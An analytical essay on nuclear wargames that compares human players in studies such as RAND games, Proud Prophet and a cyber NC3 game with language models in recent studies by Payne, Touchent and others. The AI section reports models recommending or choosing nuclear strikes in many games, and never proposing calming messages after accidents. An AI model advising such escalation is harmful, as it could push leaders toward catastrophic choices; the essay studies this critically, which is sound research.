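Ludvik mainly objects that the scenarios are hard to judge. Pauly's appendix describes one of them only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect a nuclear attack, so its absence would need no explanation. Fear of retaliation and lack of military need both depend heavily on such details.

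He also finds roughly a quarter of the coding debatable. In a game called DETEX, for example, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk to use, but the American players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous, although it reads like an argument that the weapons were impractical. Most reasons also appeared together. Fear of retaliation was the only reason in five games and impracticality in one. Reputation, precedent and ethics never appeared alone, so the records cannot show that any of those three would have been enough to stop a nuclear attack.

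Ludvik nevertheless thinks the rarity of moral arguments is a solid finding and evidence against a strong nuclear taboo. A nuclear taboo is a norm that makes first use seem unacceptable regardless of the risk of retaliation. Officials who had absorbed such a norm would presumably have mentioned it when they explained themselves.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* gives a reason to doubt this inference. Defence specialists of the period rarely used moral language in their work, and people are generally bad at explaining their own decisions. The article compares two games that rival groups at the RAND Corporation built in the 1950s. In the mathematicians' abstract game, players used nuclear weapons several times. One session began with the Americans and the Soviets bombing each other, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. The social scientists built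 a more realistic political game, in which players never used nuclear weapons. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to decide.

The article argues that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement. This is plausible, but the games differed in several ways at once. A realistic game also makes retaliation easier to imagine, so greater fear alone could explain the result.

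### What frightened and confident teams did

The cyber game can separate some of these explanations because Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned which teams had an exploit against their rival's NC3 and which had a vulnerability in their own. The handouts used almost the same words for both: a cyberattack was likely to succeed and would leave the victim unable to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown time.

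Players' restraint applied mostly to nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks, 78% attacked at sea and 88% used special forces, though only 37% invaded the rival's territory in return.

Only 97 of the 115 teams played this scenario, and nine of them used nuclear weapons. The exact 95% interval for the overall rate is about 4% to 17%. The numbers for each group are much smaller:

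| Group | Teams, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | about 23 | 5 (21%) | 7% to 44% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | about 26 | 3 (11%) | 2% to 30% |
| Vulnerability only | about 21 | 0 | 0% to 16% |
| Neither | about 25 | 0 | 0% to 14% |

The group sizes come from subtracting the sessions that stopped after the first scenario, which leaves two teams unassigned. The published percentages fit five attacks in one group and three in the other, but the total is nine, so one of the counts may also be slightly off. The intervals are wide regardless of these problems, so the 21% rate for governments with a cyber advantage is best quoted with its interval of 7% to 44%.

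The results counted against the theory of pre-emption. Teams with only a vulnerability had the best reason to use their weapons before losing control of them, yet none did, and they were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. No response plan linked a nuclear attack to fear about the vulnerability. In this group, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained.

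Some of this restraint came from doubt that the weapons would work. One player explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". By contrast, a government that believes its missiles are about to be destroyed can still fire them. The cyberattack in the game was also temporary, so players could wait without losing their weapons for good. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that a threat to communications makes leaders fire early, but weaker evidence about whether AI that helps an enemy find submarines would do so.

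Misplaced certainty explained more. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign (an attack on the rival's nuclear forces), 39 included a cyberattack on the rival's NC3. Players trusted the exploit and often played down the vulnerability, although they had read the same warnings about both.

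Because of the vulnerability, some teams also planned to predelegate or automate launch authority so that they could still retaliate. A count of nuclear attacks can miss this effect. One team told its lower commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" chose such measures but do not give a number, so the game shows that players find the idea attractive but not how often they would adopt it.

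### Games that went nuclear more often

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, report on 425 plays of an online game called SIGNAL. In each game, three people ran imaginary countries and competed over five rounds to build infrastructure, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two of them had nuclear weapons. The researchers tested whether "tailored" weapons, which have a small explosive yield or mainly damage electronics, make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they had tailored ones as well.

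The regression results reveal how often players used nuclear weapons. In a logistic regression with one treatment, the constant is the logarithm of the odds in the untreated group. Here it is 0.981, so

**ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.981, and *p* ≈ 73%**

Nuclear use occurred in about 73% of the games with only high-yield weapons and in almost the same share of games with tailored weapons. In a survey with similar scenarios, however, tailored weapons did raise the likelihood of nuclear use, so the choice of method affected the result.

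Players knew that the fifth round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. When Reddie and Goldblum removed the last round of each game, the rate of nuclear use in the games with only high-yield weapons fell to about 61%. Knowing that the game was about to end thus explains some of the nuclear use, but not most.

Part of the gap between SIGNAL and the cyber game comes from measuring nuclear use per game in one and per decision in the other. A SIGNAL game gives each of two nuclear players up to five chances to use nuclear weapons, while a cyber team makes one decision per scenario. If every chance carried an independent 12% probability of nuclear use, about 72% of ten-chance games would involve it. SIGNAL players' rate of nuclear use per chance may therefore have been much closer to the cyber teams' 9% than the headline figures suggest.

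Proud Prophet, a secret American game of 1983, ended in general nuclear war. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report on it, so War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, relies mainly on accounts by people involved. Several hundred people took part in 12 days of round-the-clock play. The American side followed NATO's actual doctrine and a realistic version of the US nuclear war plan, and a team of American officials and analysts played the Soviet Union. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins. Schelling ran the control team.

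The Soviet team used a biological weapon against Bonn, invaded West Germany and attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviets replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, and later strategic weapons against military targets. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage, and the imagined war killed half a billion people.

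By this account, the players ordered each nuclear step. That fits Pauly and McDermott's emphasis on choice better than Schelling's image of slipping off a cliff, in which a crisis runs out of control by itself. The orders also followed plans that already provided for nuclear use if conventional defence failed. Proud Prophet is evidence that this doctrine could lead to catastrophe, but a single game cannot show how often it would.

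A more recent game put players in command of military operations in a war between the United States and China and let them recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. CSIS (2024) said the study focused on military factors, minimised political ones and did not address how likely nuclear use was. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post about what appears to be the same game, reports three general nuclear wars in 15 plays. That is 20%, with an interval from 4% to 48%, but CSIS's description of the study rules out reading it as a forecast. The design also removed much of the politics that Michaels considers the main obstacle to nuclear use.

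### Rules, stakes and players

| Game | Who decided | Conditions | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians, 1950s | RAND analysts | Abstract model | In several games |
| RAND social scientists, 1950s | RAND analysts | Realistic politics | Never |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Defence secretary and top general | Real war plans, live opponent | General nuclear war |
| Cyber game, second scenario | Teams from many professions | One decision, no live opponent | 9% of teams |
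| SIGNAL | Individuals online | Points, live opponents, fixed ending | About 73% of games |
| CSIS, 2024 | Players acting as military commanders | War under way, little politics | Reportedly 3 general wars in 15 games |

The stakes inside the game probably explain much of this variation. In SIGNAL, a high-yield weapon is a card that permanently removes six hexagons from a map. A player who uses it loses nothing outside the game and may gain in the score, which depends on doing better than the others. The cyber game had no score, and its players read about a country they were supposed to protect. When surveyed, they gave reasons such as wanting to avoid "catastrophic losses and deaths".

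However, realism alone does not produce restraint. Proud Prophet was the most realistic game in the table and the most destructive. Its players were testing war plans, so they could not refuse to use nuclear weapons without departing from the doctrine they had come to examine. A cyber team, by contrast, had no doctrine and could write any plan it liked.

The effect of a live opponent is harder to isolate. Opponents can retaliate, which should discourage a first strike, but they can also provoke one. Two of the games with live opponents went nuclear often or completely, but they also differed from the cyber game in rules and players. A researcher could test the effect directly by running the cyber game with a second team playing the rival.

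### A taboo, or something else?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the nuclear taboo "remains strong" among the players in their cyber wargame. One player called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use them. Ludvik draws the opposite conclusion from Pauly's evidence. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because many of the cyber players' remarks would fit a fear of nuclear war just as well as a moral norm.

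The exploit is a better test of why players held back than the remarks are. It was supposed to disable the rival's nuclear forces temporarily, so it should have increased nuclear use if players mainly feared retaliation. If only a taboo restrained them, it should have made no difference, because a taboo forbids a first strike even when the enemy cannot retaliate. All nine nuclear attacks came from teams with an exploit, which is unlikely to be chance, so fear of retaliation seems to have been part of the explanation.

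This was probably not the whole explanation. More than 80% of the teams with an exploit still did not use nuclear weapons. They may have felt a taboo against it, doubted that the exploit would work, or thought that conventional attacks were enough. To separate these explanations, the designers could guarantee some teams that their exploit would work permanently, and make conventional weapons too weak to stop the invasion.

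How well the games predict behavior in real crises depends on why players avoided nuclear weapons. If they obeyed a taboo that leaders share, the low rate of nuclear use should apply fairly well to real crises. If leaders feel the taboo less strongly than players do, the games understate the likelihood of nuclear use.

Fear of retaliation should be stronger in a real crisis than in a game where nobody can die, so games would tend to overstate deliberate first use. The exception is the crisis that theories of pre-emption describe, in which a leader who is convinced that an attack is coming anyway may see less to lose by firing. Fear could then push that leader towards nuclear use, and a game with calm players would understate the risk.

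Concern for reputation is also hard to interpret. Officials in Pauly's study worried that nuclear use would damage their reputations, and a real president would have at least as much reason to worry. But players may also want to avoid looking reckless in front of colleagues or a future employer, which is a motive created by the game. If that motive is strong, people would use nuclear weapons more often when deciding in private, and the recorded rate is too low.

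Deciding as a group could have a similar effect. If 20% of individuals would vote for a nuclear attack, and a team of five attacks only when at least three members agree, then only about 6% of randomly chosen teams would attack. Real leaders have advisers too, but advisers cannot always overrule them. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

The cyber game was too short to exhaust its players, so it understates the risk if sleep loss and panic make leaders more aggressive. Proud Prophet's players worked around the clock, but they also had war plans to follow, and one game cannot separate the effects of the two. Boredom and detachment would make a game overstate the risk, because a player who feels nothing may launch a nuclear weapon just to see what happens. In the cyber game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared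 with 73% of people who read the same material as a survey. This is some evidence against detachment because it shows that the players were paying attention, but it does not show that they were afraid.

The lack of a live opponent most likely makes nuclear use look rarer than it would be in a real crisis. No rival fired first at the cyber teams, destroyed their submarines or misread their alerts, and a team that survived one dangerous decision did not face another. In a real crisis, each government may have to make several such decisions.

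These influences are not known to cancel out. The 9% could be too high for a deliberate first strike by a cautious president and too low for an exchange of threats over several weeks. The figure is better evidence about comparisons within the game, such as the difference an exploit made, than about the absolute level of risk.

### How well players stand in for leaders

Researchers can learn about governments from large numbers of student players if students decide much as experienced officials do, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Pauly found that officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This suggests that studies of students and the general public exaggerate officials' willingness to use nuclear weapons.

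In SIGNAL, players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to fire first, but the result was not significant at the 5% level. Work experience in national security made no clear difference. Results from the cyber game hint at the opposite of Pauly's pattern. Teams that included a nuclear expert attacked in six of 48 cases, compared with three of 49 for the other teams. This gap could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that expertise guarantees restraint.

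Weinberger's orders in Proud Prophet show that even a real defence secretary can escalate to all-out nuclear war in a game. Playing may also have changed him. According to War Room, he and Vessey afterwards rejected early nuclear use and launch on warning (firing before enemy missiles land). Because a game can change its players, officials who have played several may become less typical of leaders who have played none.

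None of these samples includes the foreign leaders discussed in most warnings about AI. Americans played the Soviet commanders in Proud Prophet, and although 29% of the cyber players came from other countries, none was listed as Russian or Chinese. The players' restraint is therefore weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese leaders would act.

### Why restraint says little about accidents

All these games mainly measure decisions to use nuclear weapons, and accidental use requires no such decision. The cyber teams never had to deal with a faulty launch system, an officer who misunderstood an order or a computer that falsely reported an attack, so their game provides no evidence that such failures are rare.

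Players who refused to fire often took steps that make accidents more dangerous. Most teams in the second scenario put their nuclear forces on alert. Predelegation, which gives commanders launch authority in advance, can reduce the pressure on a president to strike early while increasing the number of people who could launch by mistake. A government that predelegated but did not fire would still count as restrained in the game. If it gave launch authority to 50 commanders, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of launching in error during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 5%.

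Pauly and McDermott point out that some accidents leave room for a decision. After a false alarm, a leader can wait for confirmation, and a general reluctance to start a nuclear war might help. But one cyber player described nuclear weapons as being for "second strike only", and that rule would not stop a leader who believed a false warning.

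## Comparing human players with language models

Most human teams in the cyber game refused to use nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. In a widely reported 2026 study, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acted as rival leaders and crossed the study's threshold for nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. The difference could come from the players, the rules or how the researchers counted nuclear use.

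Models are attractive as players because they are fast. League and Dawson estimate that models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, while people would need months to play dozens. Officials have also begun to use models for planning. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. A human would still make the decision, but the model would influence which options the human saw.

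These games measure a model's tendency to escalate under a given prompt and set of rules. To learn whether people would behave the same way, researchers need to have people play the same game.

### The studies of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the subject in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter describe the study, one model at a time played eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, escalated most. In that training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

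Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the game with a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. When they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, the average escalation score fell by 48%. When they instead told it to list de-escalation strategies before acting, the score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Ten runs of one small model are too few for precise percentages. Still, if a user can halve the escalation score by adding a sentence, the score is not a fixed property of the model.

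Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan Strait game to 48 teams of people and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote an imaginary discussion among six players and then stated the team's decisions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a moderate one. The count also gives every action equal weight. A model could match people on sanctions and intelligence gathering but open fire much more often.

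The remaining differences were systematic. All three models chose more often than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and after the misfire they all favoured raising defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon select targets more often than people did. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

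The models barely responded to descriptions of the players. Lamparth and colleagues told them that everyone on a team was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the team's decisions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. These models were poor substitutes for a particular leader or a divided cabinet. OpenAI has since replaced all three, and newer models may follow such descriptions better.

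### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The models led two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both actions took effect at the same time.

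The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. He counted any action at 450 or above as "tactical use" and any at 850 or above as a "strategic threat". By these definitions, tactical use occurred in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. The only game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 against itself, lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

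The word "use" is slightly misleading here because two of the options above 450 are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic attack. A model that chose either threat without firing any nuclear weapons would still count as having used tactical ones. Payne mentions three strategic threats made without prior nuclear use, so actual use probably occurred in at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

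Random accidents also pushed some actions up by one to three steps, and 18 of the 21 games included at least one accident. Full strategic war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident raised to the top.

The 95% is also a rate per game, and each game contained many decisions. The models made about 650 choices, and Payne counts 28 at 450 or above, excluding the last turn of each game. Even if both players had also reached 450 on every last turn, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. The 95% is therefore not comparable with the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons in a single decision. A closer comparison is the online game SIGNAL, where the rate per game was about 73% in games with only high-yield weapons.

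Payne's rules generally gave territory to the player who chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two players' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a player who conceded when the opponent did not would normally have lost territory, so people might have avoided those options too.

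Some scenarios pushed the models further toward nuclear use. In one, they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. Such pressure cannot explain all the nuclear use, because the models also crossed the nuclear threshold in eight of the nine games without a deadline. The scenarios in those games warned of lost credibility and wavering allies but did not mention annihilation.

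GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis that came with it. The result is also weak evidence about time compression, because the deadline limited the number of turns left, not the time the model had to think. The deadline resembles the last round of SIGNAL, when players could fire without fear of what came next.

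### One model in three studies

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 and reached opposite results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions about what a real country should do in a crisis. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, although the share of nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22%.

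In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made a nuclear attack as tempting as possible. The models advised a country whose leaders expected to win a contest over resources. Its rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the prompt contained no mention of civilians. The model made only the final move, after nine rounds of escalation. GPT-5.2 nearly always launched, even when its side was already winning.

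| Study | Conditions | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question about a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Many turns, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Many turns, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final move, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

Payne's figures count whole games and include some threats, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But the results from Jensen and colleagues and from Touchent both describe single decisions by GPT-5.2, and they are about as far apart as they could be. Each figure therefore reflects how the model behaved under one study's conditions, not its general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

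The language of the prompt and of the model's reasoning can matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese runs when its side had a comfortable lead. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was told to write out its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers matched for just 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

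### Training texts or the rules of the game?

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, such as why players ignored a warning or how a team talked itself into an attack, and a model's output cannot replace that evidence.

They suspect the models escalate because of the texts used to train them. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, while far less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing their threats. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and what they say there rarely ends up in training data.

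League and Dawson suspect that the structure of the game affects how far models escalate. In their border crisis, the models described their moves in their own words and, in the two versions that stayed peaceful, set their own aims. The second version gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons but was calmer than the first, which had included nuclear demonstrations. Only the version that gave that side an explicit goal became a nuclear conflict.

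They say their few runs cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. His gave the models a fixed menu of moves and a specified way to win. Either difference could explain why the first two versions of their game stayed peaceful.

The other studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. GPT-5.2 had the same training in every study, so training alone cannot explain why it almost never chose nuclear use in one and almost always did in another. Models also behaved differently in the same game, which the rules cannot explain. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless its side was losing, while GPT-5.2 always launched. One of League and Dawson's own observations also fits the training explanation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

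To separate the explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one scenario and one model that its developer cannot update midway. The experiment would have four versions:

| | The model sets its own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes its own moves | Version A | Version B |
| The model picks moves from a menu | Version C | Version D |

If set goals cause nuclear escalation, it should be much more common in versions B and D than in A and C. If the menu causes it, it should be noticeably more common in C and D than in A and B. High rates in all four would suggest that the cause is the model, or something in the scenario that all the versions share.

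With 100 runs of each version, the researchers could estimate the overall effect of set goals to within about 10 percentage points. They could also estimate how much that effect changes when the model has a menu, but only to within about 20 points, because that means comparing two differences.

Even a clear result from the proposed experiment would not rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation. A model given a goal might escalate because its training texts contain many examples of states using force to get what they want. Testing this would require models trained on different texts. The experiment could still show whether the results of earlier studies came mostly from the rules those studies set.

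### From the model's advice to the leader's decision

These games can support claims about what an AI adviser might tend to recommend. A government that planned to use GPT-5.2 would have good reason to check whether its advice changed as a deadline approached. It should also ask the same question several times and in several languages. Another useful test would be whether the model recommends telling an opponent that an escalation was accidental. When accidents occurred in Payne's games, no model did this, although the prompts invited the models to consider it. An adviser that did the same could leave out the message most likely to calm a crisis.

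Claims about how language models compare with human players apply to a particular model with particular instructions. A military system might have different instructions, access to classified documents and extra training, any of which could change its advice.

The games cannot show how leaders would act on that advice, because no leader received any. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the model's contribution is worth studying. That is a good reason to run these games, but the outcome could still depend heavily on how leaders respond to the advice. If an adviser recommended a nuclear strike in 90% of crises and leaders followed that recommendation 1% of the time, its advice would lead to a strike in 0.9% of crises. An adviser that recommended a strike in only 2% of crises would lead to slightly more strikes, in 1% of crises, if leaders followed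 that recommendation half the time.

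## Using past crises to judge the effect of time pressure

Writers on AI often return to crises that leaders actually faced, such as those of 1914 and 1962, whereas wargame players and language models make decisions in invented ones. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* points out that much of the theory behind debates about escalation still comes from Cold War history.

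The historical argument about time compression is that short deadlines made past leaders more warlike, so faster machines will do the same to future leaders. For this to hold, leaders with less time must have turned to violence more often, and the shortage of time must have been the reason. AI must also leave leaders with less time, not more. The effect seen in crises that lasted days must also occur when leaders have only minutes to decide.

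### What the crisis data record

The obvious place to look for a pattern is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded in 1975. One of its aims, according to its *Project Info*, is to test hypotheses about how stress affects decision-makers' choices. The project's current dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 "crisis actors", the states that experienced them. It starts too late to include the crisis of July 1914.

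The cases in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) are foreign policy crises, in which a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities and a "finite time for response". The last condition limits what the data can show about deadlines. To find out whether a time limit makes leaders more violent, a researcher would want to compare leaders who had one with leaders who faced a similar threat without one, but the definition excludes the second group. The project's separate list of "near crises" does not include them either, because its cases also require an awareness of finite time.

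A narrower comparison is still possible, because a "finite" time need not be short, so the data can include leaders who thought they had months and others who thought they had hours. T. V. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, notes that the project chose "finite" to allow for pressure from leaders' goals as well as from limited time. But none of the 80 variables in the 2003 codebook records how long leaders believed they had. The closest one counts the days from when they perceived the trigger to their main response, with the day of the trigger as day 1.

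That variable measures the time leaders took, which can differ from the time they had. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October. If the announcement counts as the response, he took seven days. But according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, intelligence specialists had estimated that the missiles would not be ready to fire for about ten days. Counting in whole days also hides the differences that matter most for nuclear warning, because a president who answered an attack within 12 minutes would receive the same value, 1, as one who deliberated until the evening.

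The codebook has better measures of violence. Coders recorded whether the main response was violent, how important violence was to the state's handling of the crisis, and how intense the violence became. The intensity scale ends at "full-scale war", with no separate category for nuclear use. Even a strong relationship between haste and violence in these data would therefore be evidence about war in general.

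Recent studies of the data have mostly looked at causes of violence other than time pressure. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 to see how the opponent's first move, military spending, alliances, the stakes and domestic politics affect when states respond with violence. They accept in a note that stress and time constraints probably matter too, but they left these out to concentrate on the characteristics of states. Murauskaite (2024) analysed 360 foreign policy crises and focused on differences in power, type of government, state capacity and the use of proxies. Neither study estimates how much a shorter deadline changes the chance of violence. Published estimates of that effect are hard to find, though some may exist. Anyone who claims that the historical data show leaders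 becoming more violent under time pressure should be able to name the study and its effect size.

### Why quick responses would look violent anyway

A comparison of response times and violence in the ICB data would probably show that quicker responses were more violent, even if time pressure had no effect, because a state under attack tends to respond both quickly and with force.

An invented set of 200 crises shows how large this distortion can be. Half begin with an armed attack and half with a verbal threat. Governments respond violently to 70% of the attacks and 10% of the threats, and these rates are the same whether they act within a day or later.

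| Trigger | Responses within a day | Violent | Later responses | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Verbal threat | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All crises | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

Speed made no difference in either kind of crisis. Quick responses look more than twice as violent as slow ones in the bottom row only because attacks caused both the haste and the violence.

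The project's coders recorded how each crisis began and how important the threatened values were, so researchers can reduce this problem by comparing crises that match on both. They cannot remove it completely, because leaders may have sensed dangers that the coders could not see. The coders also dated each crisis from the diaries, memoirs and speeches of the people involved. These sources may overstate time pressure, because a leader who started a war has a good reason to write afterwards that there was no time for anything else.

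Time pressure could also make a violent response less likely. On 14 March 1939 Hitler told President Hácha of Czechoslovakia that German troops had occupied one town and were waiting all along the border. Czechoslovakia surrendered, and the codebook uses the case to illustrate "no response". Laboratory research has linked time pressure to worse decisions, including in groups, but worse decisions are not necessarily more violent.

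Selection may also skew the historical record. Beardsley and colleagues point out that a state considers its opponent's known strength before starting a crisis, and it may do the same before setting a deadline. If governments set short deadlines mainly for opponents they expect to give in, past deadlines will look safer than a deadline imposed on a randomly chosen opponent would be.

### What Holsti found in 1914 and 1962

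The best-known research on time pressure in crises is by the political scientist Ole Holsti, who studied what leaders wrote during the crisis. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) used published diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Holsti expected that as stress rose, leaders would see time as more important and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He divided the crisis into 12 periods with about the same volume of documents and measured how often leaders treated time as important. He then used a statistical test to compare the period from 29 July to 4 August with the preceding month.

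Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis and found strong evidence that leaders become more aware of time pressure as a crisis intensifies. According to Paul, Holsti concluded that time pressure was probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis".

Holsti's hypotheses about time concern how stress affects leaders' sense of time, not how a shortage of time affects the chance of war. If danger makes leaders feel hurried, a hurried government that goes to war may have done so because of the danger. His evidence therefore supports the main alternative explanation for a link between haste and violence, that danger causes both, at least as well as it supports the idea that haste causes violence.

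Two crises, only one of which ended in war, are also too few to show how time pressure is related to war. Dividing 1914 into 12 periods doesn't help much, since all 12 led to the same war. The periods can show that leaders' attention to time grew, but not how often such attention ends in war.

The Cuban missile crisis gives one reason to think that time matters. Kennedy decided early to use the time available instead of acting at once. Most of his advisers initially leaned towards an air strike, but after days of discussion the government chose a quarantine. If the missiles had been ready on the first day, the United States might have attacked. This is a reasonable guess, but it concerns a single case and can't be tested.

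Kennedy had those ten days because American reconnaissance found the missiles before they were ready. Supporters of AI in warning and intelligence hope it will give future leaders longer to think in the same way, through better sensing.

The documents from 1914 also include a case in which fear of a fast weapon led to haste. When the German chancellor wanted to leave the fleet in Norway, the Kaiser objected that Russian torpedo boats could reach the straits into the Baltic within 16 hours and close them. He reminded the chancellor of Port Arthur, where Japan had surprised the Russian navy in 1904. Holsti notes that the Russian Baltic fleet was no match for Germany's, but the Kaiser seems to have felt threatened by it, and he ordered his ships home.

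No state in 1914 could have crippled its enemy with one rapid blow, yet in the last week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed that their opponents could and would. Holsti infers that the ability to wait is not enough to prevent war. Leaders must also expect to gain more from waiting than from acting, and believe that their opponent sees things the same way.

### When leaders create the hurry

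Governments often choose their own deadlines. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that it expected Serbia to reject. The deadline was part of a policy that already accepted war, so treating it as the cause of that policy would be a mistake.

Officials who wanted to mobilise also hurried so that their rulers would have less time to reconsider. After the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, helped pressure a hesitant tsar into ordering general mobilisation, he told the chief of staff to smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. In Vienna, Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, ordered mobilisation a day ahead of schedule in case the emperor changed his mind. Holsti mentions both episodes.

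The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, is an even clearer case of urgency that followed from an earlier preference. During the July crisis he said that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse, since Russia gains advantage". But 19 months earlier, in December 1912, he had told a conference that war was inevitable and should come "the sooner the better". Russia was expanding its army and railways, and German leaders feared that its military power would grow by 40% by 1917.

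Paul uses this history to distinguish two kinds of time pressure. "Immediate" pressure occurs at the height of a crisis, when leaders must respond within hours or days. "Intermediate" pressure can last up to about three years and comes from the belief that a military opportunity is closing. He argues that intermediate pressure helped cause Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, Pakistan's offensive in Kashmir in 1965, and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

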